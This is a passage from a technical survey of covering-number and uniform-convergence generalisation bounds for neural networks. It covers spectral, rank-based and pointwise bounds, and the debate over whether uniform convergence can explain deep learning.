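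P is of order W²D, so the entropy is about PD ln W at moderate radii. Depth enters twice, through P and through the amplification. Some functions in the lower bound take enormous values, and a loss between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish them all. But the VC dimension, which depends only on the signs of the outputs, is also between order PD ln(P/D) and order PD ln P, so a smaller count requires a smaller class.

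### Weights that compute the same function

Many weight settings produce the same function, and a cover of functions needs only one of them. Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, cx) = c·max(0, x). Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the function either.

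Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use both facts. For each hidden unit, they choose c so that its largest incoming weight reaches the limit B or −B. The grid then needs no points for that weight, so H hidden units remove H dimensions. Permutations sort the remaining grid points into groups that represent the same function, and one point per group is enough. If G is the product of the factorials of the layer widths, the result is

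N(ε) ≤ (C/G) ε^(−(P−H)),

where C depends on the architecture and on B.

For every fixed architecture with at least two units in each hidden layer, Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ε^(−(P−H)), so the exponent cannot be smaller. They also prove that rescaling and permutation are the only quasianalytic (smooth in a certain strong sense) maps of the whole parameter space that preserve the network's function. They prove the factor 1/G in the lower bound for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, their proof of this factor assumes that almost every function has only one weight setting up to these symmetries, and they leave open which architectures satisfy this assumption.

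As a check, they computed how many independent directions of weight change affect the output in nine randomly initialised architectures, and found P − H for every ReLU network. The table includes three of these architectures and the digit network above. In residual networks, where a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, only some of the channels can be rescaled freely.

| Network | P | H | Share of P removed |
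|---|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs, hidden layers of 4 and 4 | 45 | 8 | 18% |
| 4 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 32, 32 and 16 | 2,817 | 112 | 4.0% |
| Residual network with four scalable layers | 4,173 | 36 | 0.9% |
| 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 100 | 88,701 | 200 | 0.2% |

In a deep network of constant width W, the share is about 1/(W + 1), since each unit has W + 1 incoming parameters and loses one of them.

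The digit network has G = (100!)² permutation symmetries, about 10^316, but they lower the entropy by only ln G, or about 728, because entropy is a logarithm. The other symmetry removes 200 dimensions at 19.3 each, which lowers the entropy by another 3,859. Together they reduce the entropy of 1.71 million by 0.3%.

The theorem as stated doesn't achieve this saving. Its constant C is larger than the plain grid's, so it improves on the grid only at radii below about 10^(−997). At ε = 0.1 it gives an entropy of 2.17 million. The theorem is useful because it settles the exponent, which also shows that removing duplicate weight settings can gain little.

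The rescaling symmetry depends on the activation function. If the activation clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, its two breakpoints fix a scale. In the experiments with this activation, the number of independent directions was the full P, provided that the units' inputs crossed both breakpoints.

### Covering a layer by sparse averaging

The other route makes the class smaller by limiting the norms of the weight matrices, and measures distance only on the training inputs. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, is the best-known example. It starts with a single layer. The rows of a matrix X are the n training inputs, and the columns of A are the weight vectors of the layer's m units. The layer computes XA and then applies the activation function. Let b be the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and let a be the sum of the lengths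 of the m weight vectors.

1. The weight that connects input feature i to unit j contributes a multiple of column i of X to column j of the output. After rescaling the columns of X to length 1, XA is a weighted average of 2dm fixed building blocks (one for each weight and sign), multiplied by at most a·b·√n.
2. Draw J building blocks at random, with probabilities equal to the weights in this average, and take their plain average. Its mean is XA, and its expected squared error is at most a²b²n/J. At least one draw is no worse than the expectation, so some choice of J blocks approximates XA with a root-mean-square error of at most ab/√J.
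3. There are at most (2dm)^J choices. With J = a²b²/ε², rounded up, they form a cover at radius ε, and

ln N_S(ε) ≤ ⌈a²b²/ε²⌉ ln(2dm).

Step 2 is Maurey's sparsification lemma. The average of a few randomly chosen terms can approximate an average of any number of terms.

For 784 inputs and 100 units, the logarithm is about 12. If a = 5, b = 1 and ε = 0.5, then J = 100 and the entropy is at most 1,200, although the layer has 78,400 weights. If each of the 100 weight vectors has length 1, then a = 100 and the bound rises to 480,000. As ε shrinks, this bound grows like 1/ε², whereas the entropy of a grid over the weights grows only like ln(1/ε).

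### From one layer to a margin bound

We can cover a whole network one layer at a time, starting with the outputs of the first layer on the training inputs. Each centre of this cover is a fixed set of inputs for the second layer, so we can cover the second layer's outputs separately for each centre, and do the same for each later layer. The numbers of centres multiply, so the entropies add up.

Let s_i be a limit on the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. If layer i adds an error ε_i, the total error satisfies

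e_i ≤ s_i e_(i−1) + ε_i.

An error in layer i therefore reaches the output multiplied by the spectral norms of all later layers, whereas in the argument with rounded weights each layer could multiply it by WB. Dividing the total error ε among the layers in the best way gives

ln N_S(ε) ≤ (b²/ε²) ln(2W²) κ², where κ = ( Π s_i ) · ( Σ (a_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

and a_i is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors in layer i. With an entropy of order 1/ε², Dudley's integral gives a bound of order 1/√n, up to a logarithm.

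To get a bound on the error rate, Bartlett and colleagues replace the zero-one loss with one that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ. This loss changes by at most a multiple of 1/γ per unit change in the output. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 then satisfy

error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( bκ/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

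where Õ hides constants and logarithms. One can also measure each a_i as a distance from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as the identity for a residual network. Networks that stay near the reference then get a smaller bound.

By 2017, experiments had shown that standard networks can fit completely random labels, so a bound that depends only on the architecture must be the same for true and random labels. The ratio κ/γ of spectral complexity to margin can differ between them. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins were similar, but after division by κ the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. By this measure, CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. During training the weights kept growing while the generalisation gap levelled off, and the normalised margins settled as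 well. These results compare distributions of margins and don't require the bound to be below 1.

The term bκ/(γ√n) can exceed 1 even for a small network and a large sample. Suppose a digit classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, and the weight vectors in each layer are orthogonal and have length 1. All spectral norms are then 1, and the a_i are 100, 100 and 10, so κ = 330. If inputs have length 1 and the margin is 0.5, the term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 435,000, about five times the network's 89,400 weights, even without the constants and logarithms.

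The product of spectral norms makes the bound looser when a network stretches typical activations much less than its spectral norms allow. If each of D layers has spectral norm 2 but leaves the length of typical activations unchanged, the margins stay the same as D grows, while the product is 2^D, which is 8 for three layers, about 10^6 for 20 and about 10^15 for 50. A better proof cannot remove the product from the bound for a class defined only by a limit p on that product, because such a class is at least as rich, up to constants, as the class of linear functions with weight vectors of length up to p, whose Rademacher complexity is of order pb/√n.

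κ also depends on which of several equivalent weight settings training produces, because rescaling a single hidden unit can change the spectral norms without changing the function the network computes.

### Replacing width by rank

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A W × W matrix of rank k has about 2Wk free parameters instead of W². If training tends to produce low-rank matrices, a bound can use the smaller parameter count.

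Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is a reason to expect low rank. In a network without activation functions, the layers multiply to a single matrix A. The smallest penalty with which D layers can produce A is D times the sum of σ_i^(2/D), where the σ_i are the singular values of A. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 to this sum for two layers but 0.40 for ten, so in deep networks weight decay strongly favours removing small singular values entirely.

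Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, give a generalisation bound for ReLU and similar networks. They measure each weight matrix by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, for some p between 0 and 2. For p = 0 this is the rank, and for p = 2 it is the sum of the squared weights. A matrix with ten singular values of 1 and ninety of 0.01 has rank 100, but the sum for p = 1/2 is 19.

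To cover a layer, they split each matrix at a threshold τ. The part with singular values above τ has low rank, and a grid over its few parameters covers it. The remaining part has small norm, and a sparse-averaging argument covers it. Raising τ makes the first part cheaper and the second more expensive. If M is the sum of σ_i^p and the inputs have length at most 1, the best threshold gives a layer with d inputs and m units an entropy of order

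(d + m) · M^(2/(p+2)) · ε^(−2p/(p+2)),

up to logarithms. For p = 0 this is (d + m) times the rank.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs and a bounded Lipschitz loss, but nothing about the training procedure. It holds for all values of p at once, so one can choose a different p for each layer after training. With p = 0 everywhere, the number of examples required is of order WkD², compared with W²D² for a bound based on counting weights. One of the two factors of D comes from the logarithm of the product of spectral norms, so the bound depends on that product only logarithmically. The table compares the leading terms for a network with D = 10 layers of width W = 1,000, where the nonzero singular values of the weight matrices are all 1. It assumes that b = γ = 1 and that low-rank matrices spread their weight evenly over the units.

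| What the bound counts | Leading term | All layers of full rank | All layers of rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | W²D² | 10^8 | 10^8 |
| Spectral complexity | κ² | 10^9 | 10^7 |
| Rank | WkD² | 10^8 | 10^6 |

Even in the best case, a bound of this type needs about a million examples, before constants and logarithms.

Ledent and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with three ReLU layers of width 300 to 700. To encourage low rank, they placed four linear layers before each ReLU layer and used the strongest weight decay that still gave 90% accuracy. The generalisation gap stayed about the same as the width increased, and their bound rose more slowly than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the best p was often 0 for convolutional layers and larger for fully connected ones. All the plotted values omit constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds grow with width but are not guarantees.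 Ledent and colleagues say that their bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

They also describe a refinement that replaces part of the product of spectral norms with the largest activations on the training set. The theorem is still limited because it requires low-rank weight matrices, while most of the evidence from trained networks concerns low-rank activations, which is a closely related but different property.

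### Trained transformers

Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, exchanges information between the positions of a sequence (attention) and then transforms each position separately (the feedforward step). Earlier norm-based bounds for transformers contain a factor C^D, where D is the number of layers and C limits how much one layer can amplify an error.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, apply the split into a low-rank part and a small remainder to a simplified transformer. It has a single attention head per layer, no residual connections, and a normalisation step that keeps every position's vector at length 1 or less. Each layer has three N × N matrices: one computes the attention pattern, one the content that attention passes on, and one the feedforward step. The class fixes limits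 on the spectral norms in advance, but as in the bound for rank-sparse networks, one can choose p for each matrix after training. If all matrices have rank k, the leading term of the bound is

√( kDN / n ),

with no factor C^D. Without any assumption on the rank, k = N and the expression under the root is the number of parameters divided by n, up to a constant. The exponential factor disappears because the cover counts parameters, and then C^D enters only through its logarithm. That logarithm is proportional to D, however. The simplified bound leaves out most logarithms, so it may hide a further factor of √D, which Ledent and colleagues keep explicit in theirs.

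Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading terms for published BERT models of various sizes. Their term grew more slowly with depth and with N than the earlier norm-based one. The best choice was p = 0 for every matrix in every model, so choosing p adaptively made no difference, and the bound reduced to a count of ranks. Part of the reason is that each head's attention matrices have rank at most 64 by design. The singular values of the feedforward matrices decay more slowly, but for these matrices the gain from a positive p was smaller than the accompanying factors in D and N.

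Sakai and Imaizumi consider the bound's absolute values likely to be vacuous, and a rough count supports this. With N = 768 and 12 layers, each with two attention matrices of rank 64 and a full-rank feedforward matrix, N times the sum of the ranks is 8.3 million. Even if all omitted constants and logarithms equal 1, the leading term is below 1 only with more than 8.3 million training sequences.

### Function spaces with no limit on width

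*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) defines function classes with no width parameter, building them layer by layer. The first class contains the affine functions w·x + b with w and b from fixed bounded sets. Each later class contains all sums Σ v_k ReLU(f_k), and limits of such sums, where the functions f_k come from the previous class and the absolute values of the v_k add up to at most 1. The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which the final class must be scaled to contain it. For ReLU networks, this equals the smallest path norm among all weight settings that represent the function, where the path norm is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along the path.

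The bound doesn't depend on the width because averaging doesn't increase a class's Rademacher complexity. A weighted average of functions can't correlate better with random signs than the best function in it. Allowing negative v_k at most doubles the complexity, and applying ReLU doesn't increase it, so each layer at most doubles it. Nakhleh and Nowak prove bounds on the Rademacher complexity and the metric entropy that in many cases grow only mildly with depth.

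For one hidden ReLU layer, Siegel and Xu found earlier that the entropy is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)) in mean-square distance. This exponent is below 2 in every dimension d, while the exponent for Lipschitz functions is d. The deeper classes are at least as large, and Nakhleh and Nowak's upper bounds for them have nearly the same exponent when d is large.

Depth adds very little when the input is a single number, because every deep class then lies inside the class with one hidden layer, enlarged by a factor that doesn't depend on the depth. A standard argument for depth is that D layers can produce a sawtooth with about 2^D teeth, but the usual construction uses weights whose absolute values add up to 6 in each layer, so the norm can grow by a factor of 6 per layer.

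A network with one hidden layer and norm 1 can change its slope by at most 1 in total, if the input weights are at most 1. A sawtooth with T teeth and slopes ±u changes its slope by 2u at each of 2T − 1 turning points, so its teeth can be at most about 1/(8T²) high, which is about 10^(−7) for T = 1,024. A deep network of norm 1 can exceed this height only by a constant factor. At any realistic radius, one ball covers all such sawtooths, so they add almost nothing to the entropy.

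### Minima that gradient descent can reach

The path norm is small only if something keeps it small, such as weight decay. The step size η of gradient descent imposes a weaker limit. Below the edge of stability, the largest curvature of the training loss is at most 2/η, and we can translate this into a bound on a norm.

Take a network f(x) = Σ v_k ReLU(w_k·x − b_k) that fits the training data exactly, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. Let q_k be the fraction of training inputs on which unit k is active, and let h_k be the unit's average output on the training set after we rescale w_k and b_k so that w_k has length 1. The largest curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient of f over the training inputs. The part of this gradient that belongs to v_k is |w_k| h_k, and the part that belongs to b_k is −v_k q_k. Since x² + y² ≥ 2xy,

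Σ |v_k| |w_k| h_k q_k ≤ 1/η.

This is a path norm in which each unit has its own weight h_k q_k. The number of units does not appear in the norm, and a unit that is active on only a few training inputs contributes very little to it.

In more than one dimension, a bound based only on curvature cannot rule out networks that memorise the training labels. Suppose all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Each training input is then the only one in some small cap of the sphere. We can give each input its own unit, active only on that cap, and choose v_k so that the network outputs the right label there. The network fits any labels and is 0 almost everywhere else. With v_k and w_k balanced, the largest curvature is at most 2√2/n, so for n = 60,000 the solution is stable for every step size up to about 42,000.

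The construction fails for one-dimensional inputs, because a unit is active on a half-line and cannot single out a training input that lies between two others. Liang and colleagues proved in 2025 that stable minima of networks with one hidden layer generalise, but at rates that become exponentially worse as the input dimension grows.

### What a cover in the uniform norm adds

A cover on the training inputs gives no approximation guarantee at other inputs, since two networks that agree on every training input may disagree on nearby ones. The covers built from rounded weights use the supremum distance, so their guarantee holds at every input.

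This matters when an adversary may alter the input. The adversarial loss of f at an example (x, y) is the largest loss over all inputs x′ within some distance of x. If f and h differ by at most ε everywhere, and the loss changes no faster than the output, their adversarial losses also differ by at most ε. Deng and colleagues conclude that the covering number of the adversarial loss class is no larger than that of the network class. The digit network's bound of 4.0 on the ordinary gap therefore also applies to its adversarial gap, for any size of perturbation.

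The bound on the adversarial error rate also includes the adversarial *training* loss, which can be much higher than the ordinary training loss and is hard to compute exactly. An attack algorithm that fails to find the worst perturbation underestimates this loss, and the bound may then not hold.

A cover in the uniform norm is also a cover under every distribution of inputs at once. This is useful under covariate shift, when the distribution of inputs changes after training but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Suppose no input becomes more than w times as likely as before. If we know these ratios, we can weight each training example by its own ratio, which makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss under the new distribution. Repeating the one-radius argument with weighted losses gives, for the gap between the two,

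gap(f) ≤ about 2ε + w √( (ln N(G, ε) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The shift does not change the covering number, but when w = 10, keeping the second term the same takes 100 times as many examples.

Deng and colleagues mention dependent data as a further use. Theorems for sequences with fading dependence often require brackets, which are pairs of functions chosen so that each member of the class lies between the functions of some pair. Each centre h of a uniform cover of radius ε gives such a pair, h − ε and h + ε, whereas a cover in an average distance generally does not.

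## Whether uniform convergence can explain deep learning

Covering a class of networks gives a bound that holds for every network in the class at once, but for networks of realistic size these bounds are vacuous. Either the covers are too crude, or no uniform bound can do much better. The debate about the second possibility began with an experiment on random labels.

### Networks that can fit random labels

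In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that standard networks easily memorise a randomly labelled data set as large as the real one they were designed for (Chatterjee and Zielinski, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, 2022). With ten equally common classes, a network that has memorised random labels has a training error near 0 and an expected error of 90%. Bounds that depend only on the architecture and on n are therefore at least 0.9 for correct labels too.

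Proving the bound only for correctly labelled data does not help much. Suppose a class can fit any labels on 2n inputs, and draw two samples S and S′ of n correctly labelled examples each. Some function in the class is right on all of S and wrong on all of S′. Its error is 0 on S and 1 on S′, so its expected error differs from at least one of these by at least 1/2. Since S and S′ are drawn the same way, with probability at least 1/2 a single sample has a function whose training and expected errors are at least 1/2 apart. A uniform bound on the absolute gap that holds with probability above 1/2 therefore cannot be below 1/2.

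The class is therefore too rich, but training on real data does not return its bad members. Chatterjee and Zielinski show this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Up to signs, every label is 1, and each input has a 1 in a coordinate of its own. Each input in the "real" data set also has a 1 in the sixth coordinate, while those in the "random" data set do not. The memorising weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit both data sets. Gradient descent from zero returns them on the random data, but on the real data it returns (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8), because all four examples push the sixth weight in the same direction. On a new real example, these weights give a prediction of 0.8, while the memorising weights would give 0.

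The usual response is to apply uniform convergence only to the functions that training returns, such as networks with small weight norms, as the norm-based margin bounds do. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined what happens when this restriction is made as tight as possible.

### A linear classifier with a small error and a vacuous bound

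Their main example is a linear classifier with more weights than training examples. Each input has a few signal coordinates and d noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/d in each coordinate, regardless of the label. The signal part has length 2/√n and the noise part about 5.7, so almost all of an input is noise.

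Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the label y times the classifier's output on each example. The signal weights become 2nu, the same for every training set. The noise weights become Σ y_i × (noise part of x_i), so they contain a copy of every training example's noise.

An example's score is the output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means a correct prediction. When n = 1,000 and d = 400,000, the signal always contributes 4n|u|² = 4 to the score, and the noise of the other training examples contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/d) = 1.6. If the example was in the training set, its own noise also contributes its squared length, 32.

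| Example | Signal | Own noise | Typical score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 ± 1.6 | 0.6% |
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 36 ± 1.6 | 0% |
| Training example with its noise part reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 ± 1.6 | 100% |

The last row refers to the bad data set. For each training set S, let S′ have the same labels and signal parts as S, with the sign of every noise part reversed. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is as likely a training set as S.

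A uniform bound on the absolute gap between training error and expected error, with failure probability δ, need not hold on a collection of unusual training sets with total probability δ. On every other training set, which we call typical, it must limit the gap for every classifier in the class. The smallest class that could still be useful contains only the classifiers that training returns on typical sets.

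1. S is typical with probability at least 1 − δ, and then the class contains the classifier h trained on S.
2. S′ is typical with probability at least 1 − δ, because it has the same distribution as S.
3. The expected error of h is about 0.6% for almost every S.
4. The error of h on S′ is 100% for almost every S.

For δ = 0.05, all four hold for almost 90% of training sets. For any such training set, h is in the class, S′ is typical, and the two errors differ by 0.994, so the bound is at least 0.99. We cannot discard the bad data sets as unusual, because each classifier has a different one, and together they make up almost all training sets.

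The general theorem holds for every small error rate t and every δ below 1/4. If d is at least a constant times the larger of n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/t), the expected error is at most t, but even the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − t.

Covering arguments for a fixed class give bounds of this kind, because they also limit the absolute gap and the bound barely loosens. The theorem therefore still applies with a finer cover or better chaining. The standard Rademacher bound for linear classifiers is 2|w|b/(γ√n), where |w| is the length of the weight vector, b the length of the inputs and γ the margin. Here |w| is about 6√n, b is 5.7 and γ is 36, so the bound is about 1.9 for every n.

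Stability explains the small gap in this example. The expected gap equals the average increase in a training point's loss when we remove that point from the training set. Removal lowers the point's score from about 36 to about 4, but the score is still almost always positive, so the expected gap is about 0.6%. Uniform stability gives only a vacuous bound, because removing a training point changes the predicted label of some very unlikely inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter name stability as a promising alternative to uniform convergence, and Chatterjee and Zielinski base their explanation on it.

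### Experiments with neural networks

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the construction with a ReLU network. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network has one hidden layer of 100,000 units and is trained by SGD on 4,096 to 65,536 examples. Its test error falls like n^(−0.5). To build the bad data set, they moved each training point to the other sphere and reversed its label, which again leaves the distribution unchanged. The network misclassified every one of these points, even when there were about 60,000. By the same four steps, every uniform bound on the absolute gap is then nearly vacuous, though here the evidence for steps 3 and 4 is experimental.

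They also trained fully connected networks of width 1,024 on MNIST with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the spectral margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like n^0.68. The weights' distance from their starting values grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew like n. Sixteen times as much data therefore divides the test error by about 3 and multiplies the bounds by more than 6.

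Whether the bounds grow with n depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 the bounds decreased, but only like n^(−0.23), compared with n^(−0.44) for the test error. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units the bounds hardly changed. At a fixed n of 16,384, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. These measurements concern particular bounds, while the constructions rule out every uniform bound on the absolute gap, but only for artificial data.

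Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations near the training points. These rarely affect predictions on new inputs, but a uniform bound has to account for every fluctuation.

### What the result does not cover

The theorem applies to specific learning problems, and its linear version needs many more noise dimensions than examples. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. They also note that their argument would not apply to a bound on L(f) − L_S(f) alone, because on the bad data set the classifier has a high training error and a low expected error, a gap that is harmless in practice.

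Some later descriptions are broader than the theorem. According to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. They proved this only for their examples, and their proof doesn't rely on models that memorise noise, since every classifier in their smallest class has a test error below t. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan limits the claim to "some example overparameterized settings".

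Bounding the one-sided gap L(f) − L_S(f) instead of the absolute gap helps less than it may seem. In the linear example, every classifier in the smallest class has an expected error of at most t, so its one-sided gap is also at most t. This bound is uniform, but we can state it only after showing by other means that the errors are small.

### Bounding a simpler model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second model g that is close to the trained model f but belongs to a simpler class. The gap splits into three parts:

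gap(f) = [L(f) − L(g)] + gap(g) + [L_S(g) − L_S(f)].

In the linear example, g can be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no errors on the training set or on new data, so the second and third parts are 0, and the first is 0.6%. But a uniform bound controls only the second part. Negrea and colleagues compare the method to a cover at one radius, in which g is the centre near f. In a cover, every function in the class is close to a centre, whereas here another argument has to bound the distance from the trained model to g.

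They also construct a surrogate for a case with no obvious noise to remove. Inputs are strings of d random bits, and a learner trained on n of them labels every input correctly except the training inputs with all their bits flipped. Its expected error is at most n/2^d, but the set of functions it can return has VC dimension at least n. The flipped inputs, with their correct labels, are as likely a training set as the original, and the learned function almost always mislabels all of them. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with random bits and averages over the replacements. It has the same mean expected error as the original, and no data set can make it fail badly, because it no longer depends on exactly where the original errs. With n = 1,000 and d = 100, replacing 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.00001 on the expected gap.

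### Uniform convergence over models with zero training loss

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) changes the class instead of the model. It studies linear regression where the label is a linear function of a few signal coordinates plus noise of variance σ². Each input also has d junk coordinates, each of variance λ/d, where λ grows more slowly than the sample size n, and d tends to infinity before n does. With so many junk coordinates, a model can fit any vector e of training residuals exactly using junk weights of squared length |e|²/λ, and these weights hardly affect predictions on new inputs.

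Zhou and colleagues study the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector with zero training loss. Its expected squared loss tends to σ², the lowest possible value. Because its training loss is zero, a bound on its generalisation gap can prove this only if the bound also tends to σ².

- Over all weight vectors no longer than the interpolator, the largest absolute gap tends to infinity.
- Over only the interpolators that training returns on typical data, the largest absolute gap is at least 3σ². Reversing the junk coordinates doubles each leftover error, so the squared loss on the reversed data is 4σ² while the expected loss is σ².
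- Over all vectors that have zero training loss *and* are at most α times as long as the minimum-norm interpolator, the largest expected loss tends to α²σ².

The third result follows from the length of the junk weights needed to fit the training data. If the signal weights give an expected loss of M, the squares of the leftover errors sum to about nM, and fitting them takes junk weights of squared length nM/λ. The minimum-norm interpolator has M = σ² and squared length about nσ²/λ, so an interpolator α times as long has M at most α²σ². This bound gives the correct loss for α = 1, and it is 1.21σ² for an interpolator 10% longer than necessary. Neither zero training loss nor the length bound is enough alone, because a long interpolator can have arbitrarily bad signal weights. The zero-loss condition also excludes the counterexample with reversed junk coordinates, since a model trained on the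 reversed data does not fit the original data.

Koehler and colleagues extended this result in 2021 to general Gaussian inputs and to interpolators in any convex set. Their bound on the expected loss is roughly the squared Gaussian width of the set divided by n. Gaussian width is a form of Gaussian complexity, so Dudley's integral can bound it using covering numbers. These results apply to linear regression with Gaussian data, not to trained networks.

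*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) shows a limit on such results when nothing is assumed about the data. It considers bounds that depend only on the learned model, n and δ, and that satisfy a mild condition on how they change with n. For many natural distributions, any valid bound of this type must sometimes stay above a constant while the true excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to 0. The bounds for Gaussian data avoid this because they are valid only for a restricted family of distributions.

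### Is there anything unusual to explain?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that neural networks do not need a new theory, because simple models can also fit noise and still predict well, and older theory describes this behaviour. Its main principle is to use a flexible class with a soft preference for simple functions instead of a small class. A union bound expresses this preference if it gives networks with shorter descriptions larger shares of δ.

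Nagarajan and Kolter's argument also covers such a bound, because it applies to bounds that assign a different fixed value to each function. In the linear example, the trained classifier contains the noise of every training example, so it has no short description and its bound must be nearly vacuous. The two positions are compatible if real networks are more compressible than that classifier, and computing the bounds would test this.

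### A complexity for each function

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, combine individual bounds with the geometry of covers. As in Talagrand's theorem, μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the function class, and μ(B(f, ε)) is the weight within distance ε of f, but here we must choose μ before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of f at radius ε is

ln( 1 / μ(B(f, ε)) ).

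It is small if f lies in a region with a lot of weight.

The pointwise dimension generalises metric entropy. If we put equal weight on the N(ε) centres of a smallest cover, the pointwise dimension of every f in the class is at most ln N(ε), because the ball of radius ε around f contains at least one centre. Other weights can lower the pointwise dimension of some functions, but not of all. The balls of radius ε around the points of a packing at radius 2ε do not overlap, so under any weights at least one of them has weight at most 1/pack(2ε), and the function at its centre has pointwise dimension at least ln pack(2ε). The best worst-case pointwise dimension therefore lies between ln pack(2ε) and ln N(ε).

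The generalisation bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average gap of a randomly chosen model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over models has an average gap of at most √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from μ. Q may depend on the data. Take Q to be μ restricted to the ball around f, for which KL is exactly the pointwise dimension. If we define the distance between two functions as the difference between their gaps, every function in the ball has a gap within ε of f's. Hence

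gap(f) ≤ ε + √( ( ln(1/μ(B(f, ε))) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

for all f and all ε at once. Li and Xu prove a version with ln ln n in place of ln √n and an unspecified constant, as well as a chained version that integrates over ε.

The bound can explain the linear example if we put all the weight on the classifier with the correct signal weights and no noise weights. The trained classifier has the same training error as this classifier and an expected error 0.6 percentage points higher, so a ball of radius 0.006 around the trained classifier has weight 1, and the pointwise dimension there is 0. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.07. This does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter, because the distance depends on the training set, and the two classifiers are far apart on the reversed data. But finding the radius requires the difference between the two expected errors, which is also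 the unknown part of the surrogate decomposition.

### Counting the directions that activations use

To apply the idea to deep networks, Li and Xu write the effect of changing the weights as an exact sum over layers. The term for each layer is the change in its weight matrix multiplied by the activations that enter the layer in the *trained* network. If those activations occupy only r directions, weight changes in all other directions have no effect, and the ball around the trained network is large. A layer with m units and m′ inputs then has about m·r relevant weights. The r directions are unknown in advance, so μ has to spread its weight over all possible r-dimensional subspaces, which adds about m′·r to the pointwise dimension. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some simplifying conditions, the result is

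gap ≤ √( (1/n) Σ (m + m′) r ), summed over the layers.

The effective rank r counts only directions large enough to matter at radius ε. The bound for rank-sparse networks has a similar form but uses the rank of the weight matrices instead of r.

Li and Xu call the full sum, including its logarithms, the Riemannian dimension. They computed it for fully connected networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10. The table adds the square root of this dimension divided by n, a rough guide to the size of the bound, ignoring constants.

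| Network | Weights | Riemannian dimension | √(dimension/n) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 33 | 2.1% |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 28 | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 | 5.8% |

The dimension falls as the networks grow, while the parameter count and the VC dimension rise. In the widest MNIST network, the activations of the last seven hidden layers use between 12 and 59 of 4,096 directions. All the values are still far too large to give an informative bound. On MNIST the gap varied between 1.6% and 2.2% with no clear trend, so the falling dimension explains little there.

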